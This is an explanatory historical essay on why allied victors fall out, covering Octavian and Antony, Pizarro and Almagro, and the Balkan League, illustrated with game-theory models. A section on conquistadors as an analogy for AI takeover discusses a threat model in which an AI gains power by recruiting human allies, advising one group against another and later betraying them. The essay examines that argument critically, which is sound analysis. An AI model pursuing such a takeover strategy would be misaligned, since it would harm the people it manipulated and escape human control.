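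Octavian sent agents to win over Lepidus's soldiers. The men were angry at the prospect of another civil war, and they thought Lepidus lazy. Sextus's former troops also feared that their surrender terms would not hold unless Octavian approved them. Octavian then rode to the camp with a large cavalry force, left the cavalry at the entrance and went in with a few companions. Lepidus's guards attacked them, and a weapon struck Octavian's breastplate. He fled, but Lepidus's units went over to him one after another. When Lepidus grabbed a standard to stop his men from leaving, the soldier carrying it threatened to kill him, and he let go.

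Octavian let Lepidus live and keep his priesthood, but took his army and provinces. Octavian now had forty-five legions and gave Antony no share of the gains. Appian writes that Octavian and Antony had long suspected they would fight each other once their other rivals were gone.

### The war between Antony and Octavian

Antony and Octavian quarrelled over the spoils. According to Plutarch, Antony complained that Octavian had given him no part of Sicily, had kept Lepidus's army and lands, and had left almost no land in Italy for Antony's veterans. Octavian replied that he would share his conquests when Antony shared Armenia, which Antony had recently taken. He also suggested that the veterans settle in Media and Persia, which was a taunt because Antony's invasion of the Parthian empire had failed.

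By then Antony was living with Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt. In 32 he sent men to evict Octavia from his house in Rome. He was also gathering his forces at Ephesus, on the coast of western Anatolia. According to Plutarch, Cleopatra had supplied 200 of the roughly 800 warships and merchant vessels there, and Antony ordered sixteen legions to the coast.

Octavian was not ready. He was taxing citizens a quarter of their income, and there was unrest all over Italy. Plutarch reports that people counted Antony's failure to attack that summer among his greatest mistakes, because it gave Octavian time to prepare. Octavian won the decisive sea battle at Actium, off western Greece, in September 31 BC. Antony and Cleopatra killed themselves in Egypt the next year.

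### How distrust can keep three rivals at peace

The triumvirate kept all three members for about seven years, and the remaining two were at war within another five. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) offers a reason why three rivals might be more stable than two. In its model, each person has a fixed amount of power, and the side with more power always wins a fight and eliminates the other. Nobody can make a binding promise not to attack a partner later.

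Suppose that three rivals have powers of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, so any two of them can defeat the third. The middle one might invite the weakest to join it against the strongest. But after they won, the middle one could eliminate the weakest. The weakest foresees this and refuses. The weaker partner in any other pair would refuse for the same reason. Since nobody can find a willing ally, all three stay at peace.

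Two rivals have no such protection. Unless they are exactly equal, the stronger eliminates the weaker, so Acemoglu and colleagues expect ruling groups of three to be more common than groups of two. Groups of three are not always safe either. If one member has more than half of the total power, it can defeat the other two together. If the two weaker members are exactly equal, they can attack the strongest without either becoming an easy victim afterwards.

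This reasoning may help explain why the three kingdoms that emerged from Alexander's empire lasted so long. But the model leaves out limited wars, such as the ones those kingdoms fought over borderlands.

### When the stronger side can lose

Wars are less predictable than this. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, keep the basic setup but make the outcome of each fight uncertain, and they use the Second Triumvirate as one of their examples. If attackers with total strength *a* fight defenders with total strength *d*, the attackers win with probability

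*a*<sup>α</sup> / (*a*<sup>α</sup> + *d*<sup>α</sup>).

The number α sets how much an advantage in strength matters. When α is 1, a side with 60 per cent of the strength wins 60 per cent of the time. When α is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the earlier model. If all the rivals stay at peace, each receives a share of the prize equal to its share of power.

The next case uses α = 2 and the same powers as before. If the weakest joins the middle one against the strongest, they have 0.60 against 0.40 and win with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The middle one will then attack the weakest, who wins that second fight with probability 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.1225), or about 0.34. The weakest has to win both fights, and its chance of doing so is about 0.23, less than the 0.25 it gets from peace, so it refuses to join.

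If the three are more equal, with powers of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, the two weaker ones win the first fight with probability 0.74, and the weakest then wins the second with probability 0.45. The weakest joins the attack because its chance of taking the whole prize is about 0.34, which is better than its peace share of 0.30. A coalition can therefore form even when both members expect to fight each other afterwards.

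The refusal in the first example does not preserve peace either, because the middle and strongest rivals would both gain by attacking the weakest together. They would win nine times out of ten. Allowing for the later fight between them, the middle one would expect about 0.39 instead of 0.35, and the strongest about 0.51 instead of 0.40.

When α is high, a rival can also be forced into a war. Suppose that three rivals have powers of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, that α = 8, and that the middle one attacks the strongest without asking anyone. The weakest has about a 6 per cent chance of winning the prize if it joins the attacker. If it stays out, it has about a 3 per cent chance, because it would probably have to face the strongest alone. It therefore joins, although peace would have given it a quarter of the prize. The middle one can count on this help, and has about a 90 per cent chance of winning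 everything. In the earlier model the weakest could prevent a war by refusing to join, but here it cannot. Polborn and Polborn find that only a small set of power distributions is stable at any value of α, and almost none is when α is above 20.

The model behind these results leaves out three things that often help to keep the peace: losses from fighting, payments to keep a rival peaceful, and risk aversion. A cautious ruler might prefer a guaranteed 45 per cent of the spoils to a 60 per cent chance of having them all.

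Losses from fighting can make two remaining rivals more peaceful, but with three rivals they can make war either more or less likely. In Polborn and Polborn's example, rivals with powers of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 and α = 2.2 are stable when fighting causes no losses. If fighting does cause losses, and these are greatest when the two sides are evenly matched, the strongest attacks the weakest because it loses little by doing so. The middle one stays out because it expects the strongest to leave it alone afterwards rather than start a war with heavy losses.

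### How well the models fit Rome

In Polborn and Polborn's reading, two closely matched rivals in Rome were much stronger than the third. In their model without war costs, the strongest can then gain by attacking the weakest while the second-strongest stays out, but only if α is between about 1.2 and 2. This fits the order of events well, since Octavian removed Lepidus, Antony did not intervene, and the two later fought each other. Their war also fits the result that two rivals are unstable.

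The details fit the models less well. Antony was on campaign against the Parthians and their allies when Lepidus fell, so he may not have had a choice about whether to intervene. Lepidus also had twenty-two legions, nearly half of the forty-five that Octavian had afterwards. If legions measured power, the formula would have given him an almost even chance, but he lost his whole army in a short struggle because his soldiers preferred Octavian. The models treat each rival's strength as fixed, but in Rome it depended on whether the troops would obey. Their reluctance to fight had already prevented a war at Brundisium.

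The models also omit legitimacy. To appear lawful, the triumvirs had the Senate approve their past and future acts in 39, and they renewed their powers when the first term ran out. In 32 Octavian had Rome declare war on Cleopatra alone, to present a civil war as the defence of Italy against a foreign queen. This probably made it easier to ask heavily taxed Italians for men and money.

Polborn and Polborn also assume that a winner's power stays the same after a victory. Octavian's grew when he took over Calenus's army and then Lepidus's, which made it more dangerous for Antony to wait. This is the shift in power that Powell's condition describes, and the loss of a common enemy made it worse. Antony and Octavian came to terms at Brundisium and Tarentum while Sextus still threatened Italy's grain supply, but they never renewed their alliance after his defeat.

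## Pizarro and Almagro in Peru, 1526–1548

Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro, the Spanish partners who overthrew the Inca Empire in the 1530s, had a superior in the king of Spain, whereas Antony and Octavian had nobody above them who could enforce their agreements. Pizarro and Almagro both held written grants from the king, and both claimed to be obeying him when they went to war over Cuzco, the Inca capital. But the king was an ocean away, and his grants did not make clear which of them owned the city.

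### The partnership and the royal agreement of 1529

Spanish expeditions of conquest were private businesses that needed royal permission. *El clero y la fiscalización imperial en la conquista del Perú* (Varón Gabai 1992) explains that the investors divided the plunder according to what each had put in. Pizarro and Almagro had worked together in Panama since at least 1519 and owned so much jointly that nobody could separate their property. Almagro was the junior partner and was good at finding supplies. A wealthy priest, Hernando de Luque, joined some of their ventures.

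Older histories describe a contract that Pizarro, Almagro and Luque signed in Panama on 10 March 1526, which promised each of them a third of whatever they won in Peru. The document is probably a forgery. Varón Gabai points out that Luque's heirs did not mention it when they sued the other two in the 1530s. According to a deed of 1535, which settled Luque's share for 13,000 pesos, the partners had not put their main agreement in writing. The first copies of the contract date from the early seventeenth century. Guillermo Lohmann thinks somebody may have altered a genuine contract. The partnership was real, but the partners may never have written down its terms.

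Pizarro went to Spain to obtain royal permission for the conquest. According to Prescott's *The Conquest of Peru* (1847), Pizarro had promised to request a high office for Almagro too. Under the agreement signed at Toledo on 26 July 1529, he became governor and captain-general for life, with a salary of 725,000 maravedís. He also received the title of *adelantado*, a frontier governor's rank, which he was supposed to seek for Almagro. Almagro got 300,000 maravedís and the command of a fortress at Tumbes, a town the Spaniards had not yet taken.

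Pizarro said that the court had refused to divide the powers. Almagro was furious and considered mounting his own expedition. Friends persuaded him to stay after Pizarro promised to give up the title of *adelantado* and to ask the king for a separate province for Almagro once Pizarro's own was secure. These promises kept the partnership together but postponed the division of Peru until after the conquest, when each partner would need the other less.

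### The division of the ransom

Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in an ambush at Cajamarca in November 1532. Atahualpa offered a room full of gold for his freedom. Almagro arrived with reinforcements a few months later, after much of the treasure had been delivered.

The Spaniards melted it down into gold worth about 1.33 million pesos, besides a large quantity of silver. They set aside a fifth for the king and divided most of the rest among the men who had been at the ambush. Prescott gives these shares of the gold:

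| Recipient | Gold, in pesos |
|---|---|
| Francisco Pizarro | 57,222 |
| Hernando Pizarro, his brother | 31,080 |
| A typical horseman | 8,880 |
| One of the better-paid foot soldiers | 4,440 |
| All of Almagro's men together | 20,000 |

Almagro had brought between 150 and 200 men, so their payment came to little more than 100 pesos each. Pizarro's men could argue that they had taken all the risk at Cajamarca, much as Seleucus had told Ptolemy after Ipsus that the spoils belonged to those who had fought. But Almagro had been raising men and ships for the same venture. An equal partnership would have entitled him to as much as Pizarro, yet Prescott found no share for him in the record of the division.

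The newcomers now had a reason to want Atahualpa dead, because while he lived, his captors could count any further treasure as ransom and keep it for themselves. Pizarro had him executed in the summer of 1533, and the Spaniards took Cuzco that November.

The partners handled their next rival much better. Pedro de Alvarado, the governor of Guatemala, landed in 1534 with about 500 men to seize part of the empire. Almagro negotiated with him, and the partners paid him 100,000 pesos for his ships and equipment. Most of his men joined them, and he went home. The partners did not have to trust Alvarado to keep the deal, because he no longer had the ships, equipment or men to break it. Pizarro and Almagro could not make a similar deal with each other, because both meant to stay in Peru and keep their soldiers.

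### Two grants and no boundary

On 21 May 1534 the king granted Almagro a province, New Toledo, which was to run 200 leagues south from the southern end of Pizarro's province, New Castile. The king also extended New Castile from 200 leagues to 270, counting from the Santiago river, just north of the equator. Nobody had measured where the 270 leagues ended, so nobody knew where Almagro's province began.

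Whether Cuzco belonged to Pizarro or Almagro depended on the length of a league. Pizarro's grant ran 270 leagues south from the Santiago River, which Prescott put at 1°20′ north. Prescott also noted that Spaniards counted 17.5 leagues to a degree of latitude. On that basis, 270 leagues are 15.4 degrees, and the boundary falls at about 14.1° south. Cuzco lies at about 13.5° south, which would put it in Pizarro's territory.

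| Length of Pizarro's province | Leagues to a degree | Southern boundary | Province containing Cuzco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 leagues | 17.5 | 10.1° south | Almagro's |
| 270 leagues | 20 | 12.2° south | Almagro's |
| 270 leagues | 17.5 | 14.1° south | Pizarro's |

Pizarro therefore had the better claim if the distance was measured due south, as was Spanish practice. Wikipedia's *Capitulations of 1534* likewise places the boundary at the 14th parallel. But Cuzco was only about 60 kilometres north of that line, and the parties had no reliable survey. Measuring along the winding coast would have moved the line north and might have given the city to Almagro.

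Economists call an agreement like this an incomplete contract because it leaves open a question the parties later need answered. Such gaps make compromise harder when each side expects a judge to favour it, just as overconfidence about winning a fight makes compromise harder in Fearon's example.

News of the grant reached Peru in 1535, just after Pizarro had sent Almagro to govern Cuzco on his behalf. Pedro Pizarro, who was not impartial because he was a relative of the governor and had fought on his side, wrote in *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru* that some who went with Almagro came back "so puffed up and haughty" that Peru seemed too small for them. Pizarro withdrew Almagro's authority, and supporters of the two men nearly came to blows in the city.

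Pizarro hurried to Cuzco, and on 12 June 1535 the partners swore a new oath during mass. They promised to remain friends, to share the costs and profits of future discoveries, and not to write to the king without each other's knowledge. Each prayed that he would lose his property, his life and his soul if he broke his word. The promise about letters suggests that each feared the other would win the king over. But the oath did not settle who owned Cuzco. Almagro left for Chile the next month, hoping to find another rich empire there.

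### The seizure of Cuzco and the arbitration

Almagro found no such empire and lost many men in the mountains. He now had the royal papers confirming his grant, and his followers told him that Cuzco was his. He returned to Cuzco in early 1537 and found Hernando Pizarro defending the city against an Inca uprising.

Almagro demanded Cuzco. Its council agreed to a truce while pilots, who knew how to measure latitude, gave their opinion. In April, before they did, Almagro's men entered the city at night and captured Hernando and his brother Gonzalo. Almagro accused Hernando of breaking the truce by strengthening the defences. In July, Almagro also defeated an army that Francisco Pizarro had sent to relieve the city, after one of the army's officers changed sides.

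Almagro's chief lieutenant, Rodrigo Orgóñez, urged him to execute Hernando and Gonzalo Pizarro, arguing that a Pizarro would never forgive an injury. Almagro refused. Gonzalo later escaped, but Hernando remained a valuable hostage.

The partners then agreed to let a friar, Francisco de Bobadilla, arbitrate. According to the chronicler Cieza de León in *Guerras civiles del Perú I* (2018 edition), Pizarro posted thirty horsemen at Mala, south of Lima, to seize any messengers from Almagro, and they did so. The two men met at Mala in November 1537, but Almagro heard that Gonzalo had troops nearby and rode off before they settled anything.

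Bobadilla's ruling dealt sensibly with the gap in the grants. A ship with a skilled pilot was to find the latitude of the Santiago river, so that both sides could measure from the same point. In the meantime Almagro had to hand over Cuzco and free Hernando, who was to leave for Spain within six weeks. Almagro's men thought Bobadilla had betrayed them. They cared most about who would hold the city while everyone waited, because possession brought revenue and might influence the king.

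Pizarro then offered to let Almagro keep Cuzco until the king decided, in return for Hernando's release. Almagro accepted and let Hernando go, but Pizarro promptly declared the agreement void and gave Hernando command of an army. Like Antony at Tarentum, Almagro had made the mistake of giving up his security first. War broke out before the king could settle the dispute, just as war would preempt arbitration in the Balkans in 1913.

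Hernando's 700 men defeated about 500 of Almagro's at Las Salinas, outside Cuzco, in April 1538. Orgóñez died in the battle. Almagro had once spared Hernando's life, but Hernando put him on trial and had him strangled in prison that July.

Clearer wording in the grants might have prevented the first quarrel over Cuzco. It would have been less likely to prevent the war once both sides had armies near the city. Bobadilla had given them a way to find the boundary, but they went to war without using it.

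### An enforcer months away

The king had tried to settle the matter before the fighting began. In July 1534 he signed orders for Tomás de Berlanga, the bishop of Panama, to investigate affairs in Peru. Under a later order, Berlanga was also to mark the boundary between the two provinces. According to Varón Gabai, he began taking evidence in Lima on 20 August 1535, thirteen months after the first orders. By then Almagro was on his way to Chile. Berlanga stayed for less than three months and left the boundary unsettled.

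Berlanga had little power over Pizarro, whom he was investigating. Witnesses told him that Pizarro and the royal officials were cheating the treasury, and one described a servant of Pizarro's pulling small gold bars out of his breeches and stamping them with the king's mark. Berlanga wrote reprimands, and the accused denied everything. Pizarro complained that nobody had helped him when he was conquering the country with a pack on his back, but now that he had won it, the king was sending him a stepfather. Varón Gabai thinks the court knew too little about Peru to govern it directly and still depended on the Pizarros.

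An enforcer who might not act has to threaten a larger penalty. In the earlier worked example, any certain penalty above 0.2 was enough to stop A from breaking its promise. If A expects to escape punishment two times out of three, the penalty has to exceed 0.6. Hernando sailed to Spain with treasure in 1539 and was eventually punished with about twenty years in prison. But Almagro was already dead, and Hernando may have expected the treasure to buy him a pardon.

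Royal justice was also too slow to prevent revenge. Pizarro had left Almagro's followers without land, and many lived in poverty in Lima. They waited for a royal judge, Cristóbal Vaca de Castro, but storms delayed him, and they suspected he would side with Pizarro. On 26 June 1541 about twenty of them broke into Pizarro's house and killed him. They proclaimed Almagro's young son, also called Diego, governor.

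Vaca de Castro carried royal authority to take over if Pizarro died. He gathered an army that included many of Pizarro's old supporters, defeated the younger Almagro at Chupas in September 1542, and had him executed. He then took the Pizarros' most productive holdings for himself or gave them to his associates, which shows that an enforcer can also want the spoils.

The last of these wars was against the Crown. New laws of 1542 threatened the settlers' *encomiendas*, their grants of labour and tribute from Indigenous communities. Gonzalo Pizarro led a revolt, and his army killed the king's viceroy in battle in January 1546. The king replaced the viceroy with a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, who came without an army but could pardon rebels and suspend the laws. Gonzalo's fleet at Panama defected to Gasca. When the armies met at Jaquijahuana, near Cuzco, in April 1548, most of Gonzalo's soldiers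 deserted before much fighting took place. Gasca had Gonzalo beheaded the next day.

Gasca succeeded because settlers needed a royal grant to hold their estates securely, and Gonzalo could not promise them a title that would last. Alexander's infant heir had also been a source of lawful titles, but his guardians controlled him. The Spanish king was too far away for any faction in Peru to control, though the distance also made him slow to punish anyone.

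### Why the Incas did not recover the country

The partners began fighting each other before they had defeated their common enemy. Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and besieged Cuzco in 1536. His forces destroyed several columns of Spanish reinforcements. About 200 Spaniards and their Andean allies held the city for almost a year.

The siege was already weakening when Almagro returned from Chile, partly because many of Manco's men had gone home to tend their fields. The partners thus had less reason for a truce, which one might otherwise expect from Phillips and Wolford's finding that a dangerous enemy can hold winners together. Almagro even tried to ally with Manco against the Pizarros, but the talks failed and Manco withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba.

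Almagro then recognised Manco's half-brother Paullu as emperor. Paullu brought him Andean troops and later went over to the Pizarros. The Spanish split therefore did not leave two weak factions facing a united Inca army. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of recent books, describes how the historian R. Alan Covey restores to the story the Andean and African soldiers who fought for various Spanish factions. The Spaniards could also replace their losses by sea. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts Pizarro's original force at about 180 soldiers, eventually rising to more than 1,000.

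Manco later sheltered some of the younger Almagro's defeated followers, and in about 1544 they murdered him. An independent Inca state survived at Vilcabamba until 1572. Spanish control elsewhere was also more limited than the chronicles suggest. Mikecz (2026), in *Re-Visualizing History*, argues that colonial authors who wrote about domination were writing from a few centres of power surrounded by a vast territory they did not control. Even so, the Incas never retook Cuzco, although they had more than ten years of Spanish civil war to exploit.

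### The conquistadors as an analogy for AI takeover

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used this history to argue against the view that an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. His examples were Pizarro, Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with only moderately better technology and strategy, even if it knows little about the region and is seriously divided.

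The divisions among the invaders astonished Kokotajlo. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him, and Afonso took Malacca against a rival's orders. Kokotajlo asked why no local ruler had played the invaders off against each other. He attributed this partly to the invaders' skill at diplomacy but mostly to other causes, and supposed that they "were united in the ways that mattered". He expected AIs to coordinate well too, and thought they could take over "even while competing fiercely with each other".

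Peru is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The partners had quarrelled over offices before the conquest, but they did not go to war with each other until they had killed the emperor and occupied his capital. Mexico is a better example, because Cortés fought other Spaniards in the middle of his campaign. While he was away, the garrison he had left in the Aztec capital lost control, and the Spaniards soon had to fight their way out with heavy losses. The infighting gave the Aztecs a real but temporary chance to defeat the Spaniards.

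Historians object more generally to the picture of a few Europeans defeating whole empires. Dyck says it is misleading to ask how so few Spaniards managed it, because they fought within large alliances whose members had their own aims. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Indigenous warriors. The historian Matthew Restall, whose work Dyck reviews, adds that local leaders often started these alliances.

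Kokotajlo accepts that allies were essential. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing in allies for the next. An AI might likewise begin by advising one group of humans against another. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their Indigenous allies and ruled over them. This betrayal makes the analogy more worrying for humans who might side with an AI, but the Spaniards' reliance on allies also means that their small force did not win by its own strength.

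The longest argument was about disease. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that smallpox had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and that their deaths set off the civil war Atahualpa had just won. He thought epidemics explained the conquests more than strategy did. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even if it had cut Inca strength by 90 per cent, the Spaniards would still have been hopelessly outnumbered. Barnett doubted that a society could still function after losing so many people. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading several histories.

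The size of the technological gap is also in dispute. The military historian Bret Devereaux thinks Native American armies were thousands of years behind in military technology, chiefly because they lacked horses, metal weapons and close-order infantry. If he is right, we can learn little from the conquests about what an AI could do with a small advantage. Kokotajlo's choice of cases also matters. He predicted he would find a third conqueror like Cortés and Pizarro, and he did, but he also estimated that six to twelve other parties wandered the Americas, found little and starved.

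Kokotajlo's expectation that rival AIs would coordinate does not follow from the Spanish record, since Pizarro and Almagro coordinated badly. Their wars did not break up Spanish Peru, partly because both factions claimed to serve the same king. Kokotajlo does not discuss what would take the place of a king among rival AIs.

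## The Balkan League, 1912–1913

In March 1912, seven months before they went to war with the Ottoman Empire, Serbia and Bulgaria agreed in writing how to divide the land they hoped to take from it. Unlike Pizarro and Almagro, who fought over a boundary that nobody had measured, they drew the border on a map and named the Tsar of Russia as arbitrator. Even so, they were fighting each other within a month of signing a peace treaty with the Ottomans.

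In 1912 the Ottoman Empire still ruled a broad strip of south-eastern Europe from the Adriatic to the Black Sea. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro had all broken away from the empire, and each wanted to bring in the people still under Ottoman rule whom it regarded as its own. Their claims overlapped most in Macedonia, where much of the population was Slavic. A Bulgarian count of 1900 found about 1.18 million Bulgarians and 700 Serbs there, while a Serbian count of 1889 found about 2.05 million Serbs and 57,600 Bulgarians. These were largely the same people classified differently, so population figures could not settle which country should have the land.

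### A border agreed before the war

Serbia and Bulgaria signed their alliance on 13 March 1912. Under its secret annex, translated in Pollitecon's *Treaty Of Friendship And Alliance*, they would jointly rule any land they conquered, then divide it within three months of peace. Serbia would get the land north and west of the Shar mountains, and Bulgaria the land east of the Struma river and the Rhodope mountains. Most of Macedonia lay in between. Bulgaria hoped it would become a self-governing province, while Serbia preferred to divide it. If the two agreed that self-government was impossible, Serbia promised to claim nothing beyond a line running south-west from the Bulgarian border to Lake Ohrid.

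According to Emerson Kent's *Map of the Balkan 1912*, the line left Veles, Bitola and Ohrid on Bulgaria's side and Skopje, Kumanovo and Debar on Serbia's. But Bulgaria agreed to accept the line only if the Tsar chose it. The land between the line and the Shar mountains was therefore a contested zone, and he could award some or all of it to Bulgaria. Read plainly, the treaty did not let him move the border in Serbia's favour. Either side could also send any dispute about the treaty to Russia for a final decision once it thought direct talks had failed.

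The line was defined precisely, by the names of the peaks and villages along it. In *Diplomatic Reminiscences before and during the World War, 1911-1917*, Nekljudov (1920), Russia's minister in Sofia, recalled that the negotiators fought over every hill, village and stream, and he wondered how they had ever agreed. They had to work from maps because a survey team might have alerted the Ottomans. Dymarski (2014), who studied Serbian diplomatic documents, found that the two governments still deeply distrusted each other afterwards.

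According to the historian Djordjević, in *Pašić and Milovanović in the Negotiations*, the Serbian prime minister, Milovan Milovanović, gave up Veles, Prilep and Ohrid, which he had once thought as indispensable as Skopje. In return he wanted Bulgaria's support against Austria-Hungary and, above all, an outlet to the Adriatic Sea. His party colleague Nikola Pašić did not think an outlet was worth so much of Macedonia. Pašić accepted that Serbia had to give something up for the alliance, but he would rather have had the Tsar impose a bad border than agree to one freely. Milovanović died that summer, and Pašić was prime minister when the time came to carry out the bargain. Jervis saw this as a weakness of human promises, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

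Greece and Bulgaria did not agree on a border and left territory out of their treaty of 29 May 1912. Project Rastko's *The Formation of the Balkan Alliance of 1912*, a reprint from an American government handbook, explains that both wanted the port of Salonica (now Thessaloniki) and had no time to argue about it. Bulgarian leaders also had a low opinion of the Greek army and privately hoped to reach the city first.

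### Victory without a coast

The war began in October 1912. Bulgaria fought the main Ottoman army in Thrace, the region west of Constantinople, while the Serbs defeated a second army at Kumanovo and occupied most of Macedonia. The Greeks entered Salonica on 8 November. Serbian troops then crossed Albania and reached the Adriatic in December, according to the historian Richard Hall's *Balkan Wars 1912-1913* (1914-1918-online, 2014).

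The great powers did not let Serbia keep the coast. Albanian leaders had declared independence on 28 November with the support of Austria-Hungary and Italy, and a conference of ambassadors in London planned borders for the new state. Serbia had given up land in the south partly to gain a port in the west, which it now would not get.

The Serbian–Bulgarian treaty almost covered this situation. It required each ally to help the other if a great power tried to annex or occupy Ottoman land in the Balkans and either ally considered this a threat to its vital interests. But Austria-Hungary instead helped create an independent Albania, and the treaty had no clause for that.

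The allies had also changed their military plans. Bulgaria had promised at least 200,000 soldiers and Serbia at least 150,000, and each was to send 100,000 of them to the Vardar valley in Macedonia unless the two agreed otherwise. In late September 1912 their general staffs agreed to assign almost the whole Bulgarian army to Thrace instead, keeping back one division for the western front. Serbia later sent two divisions and siege guns to help Bulgaria capture the fortress of Adrianople (now Edirne). The online encyclopedia article *First Balkan War* puts the attacking force there at 106,425 Bulgarians, who suffered 8,093 casualties, and 47,275 Serbs, who suffered 1,462.

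### Serbia's case for a new division

Pašić raised the question of revising the treaty privately in December 1912, in writing in February 1913 and formally on 25 May. He argued that Bulgaria had not sent the promised troops to Macedonia and that Serbia had helped at Adrianople without being obliged to. He also pointed out that Bulgaria had gained Thrace while Serbia had lost the Adriatic coast. Bulgaria replied that the border had nothing to do with the military convention, according to *The reconstruction of South-Eastern Europe*, a Serbian writer's wartime account.

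Bulgaria was right about the wording of the treaty. The allies had linked rewards to contributions only for captured trophies, not provinces, and were to divide the trophies according to how many men each had in the battle. But Serbia's complaint was more than a pretext, since people often feel that those who contribute more should receive more, an idea tested in experiments discussed later. Bulgaria could have made a similar argument, because its army had kept the main Ottoman force away from the Serbs.

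Serbia made some of its demands before circumstances changed. It claimed Prilep and Ohrid in a secret circular in late September 1912, before the fighting started and two months before Albania declared independence. As its army advanced, Serbia also demanded Bitola and then a shared border with Greece. Losing the coast strengthened its case for land it already wanted.

### Why the arbitration failed

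By the spring of 1913, the armies' positions looked very different from the agreed division:

| Area | Treaties of 1912 | Main occupier, spring 1913 | After the second war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested zone, including Skopje and Kumanovo | The Tsar to decide | Serbia | Serbia |
| Veles, Prilep, Bitola and Ohrid | Bulgaria, unless Macedonia became self-governing | Serbia | Serbia |
| Salonica | No agreement | Greece | Greece |
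| East of the Struma and the Rhodopes | Bulgaria | Bulgaria | Bulgaria kept part; Greece and the Ottomans took the rest |

If the Tsar kept to the treaty, Serbia could only lose territory through arbitration. The best possible award was the agreed line, which would still have required Serbian troops to leave Veles, Prilep, Bitola and Ohrid. Any other award would also have taken land from Serbia in the contested zone. Bulgaria had much more to gain, but only if Serbia obeyed the decision.

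Occupation also gave Serbia and Greece time to weaken the local support on which Bulgaria's claim rested. Their authorities closed Bulgarian schools, drove out teachers and clergy, and pressed villagers to declare themselves Serbs or Greeks. In March 1913 Serbian officials told the people of Veles that their town would stay in Serbia.

Serbia and Greece drew together because both wanted to keep this land. Bulgaria refused to discuss a partition with Greece or a revision with Serbia, so the two signed a preliminary protocol with each other on 5 May (Paschalidou, 2022, *Treaty of Bucharest*). They agreed to fix their borders with Bulgaria by "effective possession" and a balance among the three states (Pollitecon, *Secret Protocol Between Greece And Serbia*), so each would keep most of what it had taken.

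In the Treaty of London of 30 May, printed in Pollitecon's *Treaty of London*, the Ottoman Sultan gave up nearly all his remaining European land, apart from Albania, to the allied rulers jointly, but the treaty did not divide it among them. The peace also allowed Bulgaria to move its armies from Thrace towards Macedonia. Two days after the treaty, Serbia and Greece made a secret pact against Bulgaria. BTA's *1913 Treaty of London Brings the First Balkan War to an End* dates the pact to 19 May by the older calendar.

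Both sides also doubted the arbitrator. Serbs remembered that in 1878 Russia had tried to give Bulgaria almost all of Macedonia. Russian diplomats had just advised Bulgaria to give up some towns that Serbia had promised not to claim. According to *The reconstruction of South-Eastern Europe*, people in Belgrade heard that the Tsar had already decided for Bulgaria, while people in Sofia heard that the arbitration was a trap to strengthen Serbia's claims.

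On 8 June the Tsar reminded both kings that they had to submit to his decision, and warned that whoever started a war would answer for it. Both governments accepted arbitration about two weeks later, but they understood its scope differently. Pašić told the Serbian parliament he had agreed because he believed the Tsar would look beyond the limits in the treaty. One deputy added that Serbia could not accept any award that ignored its need for the Vardar valley. Bulgaria's embassy in St Petersburg reported that the Tsar would stay within the treaty's limits.

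### Bulgaria's decision to attack

Bulgaria could not keep its army waiting for long. The soldiers had spent the winter and spring in the field, and most wanted to go home for the harvest. On 21 June their commander, General Savov, warned that if they demobilised, Serbia and Greece would keep the occupied land. The next day the prime minister, Stoyan Danev, told his ministers that Serbia would probably fight even after the Tsar issued an arbitration award, and that it would be hard to reassemble the army in the autumn. This predictable shift in power created a commitment problem, because Serbia could promise to obey the Tsar but would have less reason to do so once the Bulgarian soldiers had gone home.

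A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much Bulgaria had to trust Serbia. Suppose the land is worth 1 to Bulgaria and the Tsar is certain to award it to Bulgaria. Waiting is then worth the probability that Serbia hands the land over. If Bulgaria thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war and expects to lose 0.1 through fighting, attacking is worth 0.6, so it will wait only if it thinks Serbia is more than 60 per cent likely to comply. If its chance of winning were only 30 per cent, attacking would be worth 0.2, and it would wait if it thought Serbia was more than 20 per cent likely to comply.

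Danev's colleagues persuaded him to try arbitration first, and a Russian gunboat was ready to take him across the Black Sea. But on the night of 29–30 June, Bulgarian troops attacked the Serbs and Greeks on Savov's orders, without a declaration of war. Savov told his generals that the attack would speed up Russia's decision, make the allies more willing to compromise and gain territory before the great powers stepped in. Several ministers had not known about the plan. They forced Savov to halt the offensive and dismissed him. He later said he had only followed an order, and many blamed King Ferdinand.

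Serbia and Greece kept fighting after Bulgaria stopped. They drove the Bulgarians back, and then Romania and the Ottoman Empire invaded Bulgaria. Bulgarian leaders had badly misjudged their chances. They still judged the Greek army by its defeat by the Ottomans in 1897. Fighting as allies had not corrected this impression, because the Bulgarians had fought mostly in Thrace and the Greeks elsewhere. Their embassy in St Petersburg had also warned that Romania would certainly invade and that Russia would not protect Bulgaria.

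Under the Treaty of Bucharest of 10 August 1913, Bulgaria lost most of Macedonia to Serbia and Greece, and southern Dobruja, on the Black Sea, to Romania. It returned Adrianople to the Ottomans in September. Over both wars, Bulgaria lost about 65,000 men, Serbia at least 36,000, Greece 9,500, Montenegro 3,000 and the Ottomans as many as 125,000, according to Hall in 1914-1918-online. Tens of thousands of civilians also died.

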